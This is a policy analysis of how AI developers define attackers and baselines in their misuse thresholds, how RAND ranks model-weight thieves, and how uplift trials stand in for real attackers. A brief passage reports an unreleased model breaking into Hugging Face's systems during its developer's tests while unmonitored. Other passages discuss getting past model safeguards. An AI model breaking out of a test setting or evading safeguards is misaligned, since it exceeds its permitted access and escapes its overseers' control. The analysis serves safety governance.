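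| Developer and version | Person or group | Harm | Baseline | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Existing types of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated | Anthropic keeps or improves its current "ASL-3" protections, such as programs that screen conversations |
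| Anthropic, v3.4 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more uses; advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, v2 (April 2025), High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls |
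| OpenAI, v2, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | A highly dangerous novel threat; for a model working alone, a regulated or novel biological one | None stated | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate protections |
| OpenAI, v2, High (cyber) | Nobody named | Automated attacks, or automated discovery and use of software flaws | "Existing bottlenecks" | Safeguards and security controls |
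| Google DeepMind, v3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | Additional expected CBRN harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | The company considers the risk heightened unless it adds protections |
| Microsoft, High | An expert with PhD-level education, or a medium-skilled person | A novel CBRN threat for the expert, a known one for the other | None stated | Informs decisions about protections and release |
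| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Known medium-impact weapons for the cells, high-impact ones for the groups | None stated | Depends on the amount of uplift; at the top level, development stops if Meta cannot reduce the risk |

### Who counts as a novice?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is more expertise than the word suggests. Anthropic's example for its corresponding threshold is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft calls someone with that sort of education "medium-skilled". G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory biology experience.

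A civil engineer has the kind of degree Anthropic gives as an example and would probably count as medium-skilled under Microsoft's definition. But she may not qualify as a novice under OpenAI's definition, which requires a *relevant* background. Two developers could therefore test equally capable models on people with quite different backgrounds, and both could accurately report that people with basic training got little help.

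In Microsoft's levels, the attacker's skill trades off against the danger of the threat. At its Medium level, as METR quotes it, the model gives an expert some help with a known threat. At High, it gives an expert meaningful uplift towards a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person meaningful uplift towards a known one. At Critical, it gives an expert meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat significantly easier for a low-skilled person.

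The weakest attacker therefore appears at the highest level. For a given weapon, a threshold is harder for a model to reach when the attacker is weaker, because the model has to supply nearly everything an unskilled person needs to obtain the weapon. This differs from a nuclear exercise, where a stronger attacker makes the test harder for the site.

Even a precise definition of a novice would leave open how many novices the model has to help. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or 100 per cent. If 1,000 people with the right background seriously tried to make a known biological weapon, at 0.01 per cent there would be about a one in ten chance that the model enabled any of them to succeed, while at 100 per cent all of them would succeed.

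The same commentator was fairly relaxed about misuse of models that stay on the developer's servers, expecting people to notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed it on a large scale. The developer could then withdraw the model. That expectation is reasonable for most cybercrime, which criminals repeat many times, but less reassuring for biological weapons, because the first successful attack might be large.

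Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to answering the commentator's question. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is, so a small increase in the chance of success could cross the threshold if enough people were likely to try. Working this out would require estimates of how many people want such a weapon, how many of them would act and how much the model would improve their chances, none of which the threshold includes.

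OpenAI has responded to the uncertainty cautiously. When it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, it treated the model as having reached the High biological threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was probably the right decision. It also meant that OpenAI did not have to define the novice, since it turned on the protections without showing that a novice would succeed.

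### Anthropic's well-resourced team

The most detailed description of an attacker in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a "well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at leading international institutions. It adds that it is interested in teams that would be realistic for actual attackers. The IAEA similarly asks governments to describe a credible combination of traits in a DBT.

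The team lacks only a world-leading specialist, whom it would normally have to recruit from a small pool of perhaps hundreds of people. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist throughout the whole process, from designing the weapon to using it.

This gives evaluators a fairly clear comparison between a team with the model and the same team with the specialist. They can't run it in full, because nobody should build the weapon and few of the specialists will have time to take part. But they know what result they are trying to predict, which is less clear when the threshold is "meaningful uplift".

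Anthropic settled on this description recently. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". By July the threshold no longer mentioned state programmes.

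Unlike a nuclear licensee, a company that writes its own description of the attacker can also rewrite it. It is hard to tell whether this change made the threshold easier or harder to cross. A team with a few million dollars starts with less than a state programme, so a model could add more. But under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold by substantially speeding up an existing programme. Now it has to substitute for a leading specialist, and the weapon has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19. The new threshold also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the old one covered.

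Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, so recommending protection against a strong attacker does not commit the company to stopping one. For novel weapons, it recommends that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to get round a model's safeguards reliably. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with basic technical backgrounds, and to extend them to more kinds of use.

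Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of development. This could well be true, but the attacker in the threshold still differs from the one the company's minimum protections were meant for. Someone who read only the threshold would probably assume they were the same.

### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

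OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe the targets but not the attacker. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The user could have any level of skill or funding. The NRC's public DBT similarly includes "a cyber attack" without describing who carries it out.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, partly fills the gap. In its corresponding tier, the model provides substantial uplift to "small organizations". This distinguishes the user from a large intelligence agency but gives no number, so the term covers both a gang of three and a company of forty.

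Leaving out the attacker makes more sense at OpenAI's Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. A person who only has to state a goal needs almost no skill. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

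The attacker still matters for the model's safeguards. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to trick Astra into helping is much easier to stop than a group that works on it for a year and opens new accounts whenever OpenAI closes the old ones. Both might get the same help from the model if they succeeded, so a threshold based on the model's abilities cannot distinguish between them.

The thresholds may soon change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was responding to the evidence about Astra and to a break-in by a different unreleased model, which had gotten into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it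 had underestimated the model's abilities. A better description of malicious users would not have helped, because the model broke in during OpenAI's own tests. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is a comparison, so a threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and Google DeepMind compares its models with having no generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against the best AI models of 2023. Those models could already explain a good deal of science, so the same model would show less uplift against Anthropic's baseline than against the other two.

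The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines instead advise developers to account for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models, and to assess only the risk that the new model adds. Each release adds to those tools, so later models are compared against a higher baseline.

Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by two percentage points over the model before it. After ten models, the chance is 20 points higher than at the start. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one would never measure an increase of more than two points, and could release all ten while truthfully reporting that each had added little. Measuring from a 2021 baseline would show the full 20-point increase.

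A moving baseline is still better for some decisions, such as whether to withhold a new model. If attackers can already download an equally capable open-weight model, withholding the new one may protect hardly anybody, and a comparison with 2021 would not show this. A fixed baseline is more useful for deciding when people with a given background have become dangerous enough that stronger defences are needed against them, whichever company's model they use.

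Fixed dates are also hard to reproduce in a test. An evaluator who wants to recreate 2021 has to keep AI away from the control group, but search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of their results, and participants may have learned things from chatbots beforehand.

### Time, money and other missing details

None of these thresholds specifies how long the attacker has. A biology graduate counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition whether they have a weekend or two years. The time available affects how much a model helps, because much of what it offers is speed. Someone who needs to finish in a month might gain a lot from a model that answers questions immediately, while someone with three years could learn much of the same material from textbooks and courses.

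Anthropic is the most specific about money, describing a well-resourced team as having "millions of dollars", which could mean two million or ninety million. Google DeepMind refers to low and medium resources, and Meta to groups that are "well-resourced" or have "extensive resources", but neither threshold gives a dollar figure. OpenAI's and Microsoft's weapons thresholds do not mention the attacker's money.

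G42 is unusual in describing a single individual. Anthropic's lower threshold covers "individuals or groups", so it doesn't limit the number of attackers. Meta's "small cells" is closer to the "small group" that the NRC dropped from its theft DBT in 2007.

The developers mostly assume that the attacker still has to get access to materials. Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to "create/obtain" a weapon, and one of Meta's scenarios includes procurement. Neither specifies what the attacker has at the start. A graduate student with a key to a university laboratory and a graduate who works in an office may have the same education, but the office worker would need much more help from the model.

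OpenAI discusses materials most directly when explaining why its tests focus on biological and chemical threats. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The *Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological help as an area for research, without a threshold. Its description of that area includes accelerating a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". The thresholds in the table do not mention avoiding detection, although any real attacker would have to worry about getting caught.

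The capability thresholds also leave out attacker persistence. Anthropic addresses it indirectly by recommending that developers be able to show their model safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". A defence that fails when the attacker tries again the next day would not meet that standard.

One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a category of risk is that people could not already cause the harm with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". But its weapons thresholds don't specify a cost, and they describe the threat actor only by education or expertise.

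There are reasonable arguments for describing attackers loosely. Microsoft says qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while people are still learning how to assess these risks. A very detailed description could also lead a developer to test for only that attacker and overlook slightly different ones. And published thresholds may be less detailed than a developer's own documents, such as the threat models that an internal group of leaders at OpenAI reviews and approves for each tracked category.

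The argument about flexibility applies better to the threshold than to the test. A company can keep a broad threshold and still state, with each result, which attackers it considered and how much time and money it assumed they had. Secrecy is also a weaker excuse for an AI company than for a nuclear plant, because attackers would gain little from learning that the company had assumed a six-month project when it tested its model.

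### What official guidance asks for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft would have developers fill in many of these details. It recommends that they write threat profiles before training, base them on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and record how they chose the profiles and why they think the list is broad enough. For each profile, the institute recommends that developers estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and consider the attackers' motives, willingness and capacity, and how many of them there may be.

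The institute also advises developers testing model safeguards to compare their red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it more access to the model or an easier task. The developer should then record what the team had. To make this comparison, a developer must first decide how much time and money the attacker has, which most thresholds do not specify.

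However, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft does not propose any values itself, and neither does the IAEA's model DBT. A public authority fills in a DBT, but under the voluntary guidelines the developer writes the profile, judges whether it is adequate and decides how much of it to publish.

The institute acknowledges that developers may not be able to reproduce an attacker's time, facilities or specialist knowledge, that trying to do so realistically may be dangerous or unethical, and that some of the relevant expertise is closely guarded. These are good reasons to treat the results cautiously, but a developer can still write down which attacker it was trying to imitate and where the imitation fell short.

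Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, companies that sign the code define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. A tier can meet these conditions without naming an attacker. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

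The requirement that tiers be measurable could still push companies to be more precise. They can't measure "meaningful" help to a novice until someone has chosen the novices, the task and how large a difference counts. OpenAI chooses in advance the evaluation scores that would indicate a model may have reached a tier. It then weighs a model's scores with other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. This is sensible given how imperfect the tests are, but it leaves a lot to the company's discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, raises a similar concern about that company. It welcomes the latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

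OpenAI's two frameworks also pair the same description of an attacker with different thresholds for severity. The second biological tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording about novices, known threats and the tools of 2021. But the *Preparedness Framework* covers harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a novice used a known chemical to kill 200 people would be severe enough only for the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

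## What do attacker tiers for model theft specify?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five tiers of attackers who might try to steal a model, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and gives each a team size, a length of time and a budget. Developers' misuse thresholds are much less precise and rarely specify how many people an attacker has or how much time they can spend.

The report concentrates on weights because they are the result of all the money, data and research that went into training. A thief who gets them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and needs little more than the computing power to do so.

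| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Many individual professional hackers |
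| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
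| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The tiers' titles are only illustrations, and RAND says the definitions override them. A criminal group that could match 100 specialists working for a year with a state's resources would therefore belong in OC4. The NRC also judges attackers by capability but keeps the number of attackers secret. RAND can publish its numbers because they don't reveal what any particular company is prepared for.

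The budgets cover one operation and leave out what the attacker has already spent on tools and access. This matters most for states, which can reuse the same tools against many targets. If a company estimates that breaking in from scratch would cost an outsider $30 million, an OC4 operation with a budget of $10 million may still be able to do it.

The tiers are also unevenly spaced. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4, and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, so an operation with 300 people and $100 million would exceed OC4 but fall well short of OC5's limit. A company prepared only for OC4 could not assume it would stop that operation.

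Insiders don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skills but already have access to systems that ten professionals would need months to break into. RAND put insiders and teams of that kind in the same tier, OC3, because defending against them takes a comparable investment, although the defenses only partly overlap.

### From attacker to security level

Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed against its attackers. To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Experts gave estimates from 1 to 5 of how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for each tier. RAND then generally placed the defence against an attack in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1.

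Eight kinds of attack scored 1 for the first three tiers but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company needs to address them only if it wants a level above SL3. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

The scores summarise expert opinion rather than measured rates of success. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. RAND does not present its lists of measures as a compliance standard or say which level any given model needs.

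RAND also claims less for its security levels as the attackers get stronger. SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, SL4 can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority ones. Even a system that stops most attacks may not be secure enough if there are many attackers. If it stops nine in ten operations and ten independent teams each attack it once, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though these would be spread over many targets.

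### The attackers Anthropic covered and left out

Developers have used such tiers to decide which thieves to prepare for. Google DeepMind used RAND's third tier to separate likely misusers from likely thieves. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic cited RAND's report as guidance but wrote its own list of attackers for the ASL-3 Security Standard, which applied to its more dangerous models.

The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks. Whether the standard covered a state's hackers could therefore depend on whether they targeted Anthropic specifically.

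A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the word "employees", defining them as anyone who had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it. Even a junior engineer with that access would count as sophisticated. RAND's OC3, by contrast, explicitly includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior researcher.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained that the weapons risk it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model. It thought a widely usable way around the model's safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model anyway.

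The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model. But one employee who posted the weights online would give many people an unguarded model, and the developer could not take it back. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. The number of employees who could do this affects how likely a leak is, but not how many people could use the model afterwards.

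Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the list. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, was still the current version in early December. Anthropic says that specifying a list of controls for future models was too rigid, and that it would rather describe the argument a developer should make and the actors it should address. Its recommendations for the whole industry now describe the thieves as follows:

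| If a model could | Who should not become much more dangerous by stealing it | Suggested security |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
| Replace a leading specialist in making novel ones | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly RAND's SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
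| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, including AI | Any team, including one backed by a top-tier state | Roughly RAND's SL4, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers |

For automated research, Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against insiders with the most access possible, including the chief executive. This is far stricter than the 2025 footnote, but it is only a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan for known weapons still relies on its ASL-3 protections, and only the superseded policy specifies exactly which attackers those protections were meant to stop.

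The recommended security level for automated research also seems too low. RAND designed SL4 to withstand a state's standard operations and SL5 to withstand its top-priority ones. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority for some states. Anthropic may answer that "roughly" SL4 is only a starting point. It also suggests that developers need not treat actors bound by a credible safety regime as threats to each other's weights, so a developer could leave a powerful state out of its threat model because of an agreement with that state.

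### Leaving the strongest attackers to the state

The 2025 list leaves out the strongest attackers, as nuclear practice does through exclusions such as "enemy of the state", but for a different reason. The NRC leaves out attackers whom private guards can't reasonably be expected to defeat. Anthropic said it left out the strongest attackers because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

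An army that the NRC leaves out of the design basis threat could still wreck a reactor, so someone other than the plant's operator has to stop it. If Anthropic was right that a state would gain little by stealing its model, nobody needed to stop that theft to prevent a catastrophe. An attacker's small gain is a better reason to exclude it than the defender's inability to stop it, provided that the state doesn't publish the model, sell it or lose it to another thief.

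Anthropic's reason also depends on the model. A new model may help a state programme that its predecessor could not, whereas a reactor doesn't become more useful to a foreign army each year. The 2025 policy allowed for this by requiring models that could dramatically accelerate AI development to meet at least ASL-4, a stronger standard that would have protected against theft by state-level attackers.

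Once a model is valuable enough for a state to mount a major operation to steal it, an AI company, like a nuclear licensee, faces an attacker it probably can't defeat alone. RAND expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. It mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state, and it warns that a company will have a much harder time if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

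### Is the highest level reachable?

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security and for keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, even though RAND avoided measures that needed novel research or were of unknown feasibility.

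The experts disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a company could spend years reaching SL5 and still have its model stolen by an OC5 attacker.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND publication, applies the same attacker tiers to the theft of research ideas, such as a new training method. It draws on consultations with 20 experts, starting with a workshop in May 2025. It describes reaching the top security level as a long construction project. A company would need isolated and physically hardened facilities, vetted staff, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. It would also have to ban remote work on its protected ideas.

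Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the facilities alone could take years and that some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help. They advise companies that might eventually need such protection to start planning now. Some experts stressed lost productivity and others stressed the need for security, but generally neither group disputed the other's concern. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity.

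Ideas may be harder to protect than weights. Weights are very large files that a company can keep on a few servers, while a researcher can give away a valuable idea in a conversation. A state with enough computing power and engineers could use stolen ideas to build its own models, so a company that protected only its weights to SL5 might still lose much of its advantage.

Anthropic promises in its policy to pursue "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it reported in April 2026 that it had launched them. It calls the approaches ambitious and possibly unconventional, which suggests that it doesn't expect existing methods to be enough.

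### Why the tiers don't carry over to misuse

RAND's report excludes the misuse of legitimate access. Its tiers rank attackers by how well they can break into a company before they get any help from the model, whereas a misuse evaluation has to consider what people could do with that help.

A professional hacker who knows no biology belongs in OC2, while a virologist with a well-equipped laboratory and no hacking skills barely reaches OC1. But in a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the virologist would probably be more dangerous.

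RAND's scale also works because each tier includes the abilities of the ones below it. Uplift has no such order. In its 2025 exclusion, for example, Anthropic counted targeted state programmes among both the most capable thieves and the actors who would gain least from the model.

The budgets would also mislead evaluators, because they cover only the theft. RAND's OC3 attackers can spend up to $1 million on stealing the weights, but the tier doesn't specify whether they have any money left for equipment and materials, or anyone who knows how to use them.

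AI complicates the ranking of attackers, even for theft. RAND measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and the 2026 report reproduces the 2024 definitions unchanged. A small team with a model that can find and exploit software flaws, as OpenAI's Astra can, may now match a much larger team from 2024. The definitions can accommodate this because they compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do, but a company would have to keep reconsidering which real groups belong in which tier.

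A ranking like RAND's is more useful for one part of misuse, getting past the model's safeguards, because a larger team with more time has a better chance of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a testing goal meant partly to help the company stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers "with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards". But team size and time are little help in predicting what happens afterwards. Ten skilled hackers might get past the safeguards within a month and still not understand the biology in the model's answers.

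## Who stands in for the attacker in misuse evaluations?

Real attackers won't take part in experiments, so a developer that wants to know how much its model would help one has to recruit other people as stand-ins, much as off-duty guards once played the attackers in mock attacks on American nuclear plants. The evaluator also decides how long the recruits get, which tools they can use and whom to compare them with. In making these decisions, the evaluator assumes a particular kind of attacker, even if nobody writes that assumption down.

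Four trials published in 2026 show how much the descriptions vary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also tested beginners, but on biology problems they could solve at a computer. A team based mainly at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write attack plans. And Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs for the April 2026 system card of its model Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety.)

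| Trial | Stand-ins | Time | AI models | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | 39 four-hour sessions | Leading models of mid-2025, without safety filters | Internet only | 5.2 per cent finished the main tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Leading models of mid-2025, with safeguards | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
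| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, most with at least one relevant college course | One or two days of planning | One unreleased model | Internet only | Material uplift for one of four weapon types |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists with PhD-level training | 16 hours | Mythos Preview without safeguards; Claude Opus 4.6 | Internet only (six people) | Significantly better written plans with Mythos Preview, but none complete |

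In the laboratory trial, for example, the stand-in for the attacker was a beginner who worked alone for up to 156 hours without a teacher. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they also barred participants from studying between sessions or asking anyone for help, both of which a real attacker could do. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says researchers don't yet know whether such trials over- or underestimate the real effect.

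The version of the model used in a trial also affects which attacker the trial represents. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic removed the safeguards from Mythos Preview for its trial. Both trials therefore represent an attacker who has already got past a model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' participants had to deal with the safeguards themselves, and 89.6 per cent of them reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed.

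### Small early trials

RAND's 2024 red-team study is now mainly of historical interest. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found about 64 per cent of the time. But with 15 teams RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023.

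OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4, also published in 2024. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with PhDs and half were students. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), participants who used the model were at most slightly more accurate than those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that, unlike those two trials, involved laboratory work. Participants attempted a common but complex procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The pilot was too small to produce statistically significant results, but the researchers thought that watching people work with the model was still useful because it suggested points where controls might limit misuse.

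### The same models, two very different results

Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with an expert baseline. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on their main measure, which was whether people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of 77 people with AI completed it, compared with five of 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

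The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, so the headline result is much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears.

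Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, it makes a very large average effect unlikely for lone beginners using the models of mid-2025.

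Both trials gave people OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, so the tasks explain the trials' different results better than the age or strength of the models does. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a computer, a participant could do well largely by passing on the model's answer, and many would have done better if they had interfered less. In the laboratory trial, participants had to carry out the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

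Zhang and colleagues' participants may also have been better at using AI. Some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, while Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour introduction. Forty per cent of the laboratory participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model. The term "novice" doesn't capture this difference in skill, because a novice in biology can be an expert at getting answers from a model.

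The laboratory and computer results are both informative, but about different attackers. Someone working alone needs both knowledge and practical skill. A group that already includes a competent laboratory worker may mainly lack knowledge, so the computer trial could be the better guide for that group. Hong and colleagues excluded competent laboratory workers by limiting prior experience to two weeks.

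Even a reliable measure of novice uplift would be only one part of a risk estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably thought that novices' abilities would not affect many of the people or events that could cause an outbreak.

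### Do beginners gain the most?

Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. But one of them warned that people may not notice the model's mistakes outside their own field.

Later testing supports that warning. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the result is at most weak evidence against the usual assumption.

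On one task, Hong and colleagues found no link between participants' prior biology experience and how much AI helped them. But almost all the participants had little experience, so the study could hardly have shown how experts would differ. An evaluator who has tested only one group can't safely assume that another would benefit more or less.

### An attacker with a budget and a biography

Amazon's trial comes closest of these to describing the attacker in advance. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education for each type of weapon. For biology, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. A biology graduate fits Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background, but would have been too qualified for Amazon's biology group.

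Gupta and colleagues also gave participants a profile of about one page, based on real attackers, that described the character's life history, motives and path to extremism. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone extremist with $7,500, and the nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000. Most published capability thresholds don't specify exact amounts of money.

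One group of participants wrote a plan with the model, a second wrote one without it, and a third wrote one without it and then used the model to revise it. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise.

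Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits when they retested it. Experts rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in all four fields, though, from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry. If Amazon had examined only what the model wrote, it might have concluded that all four fields were equally urgent.

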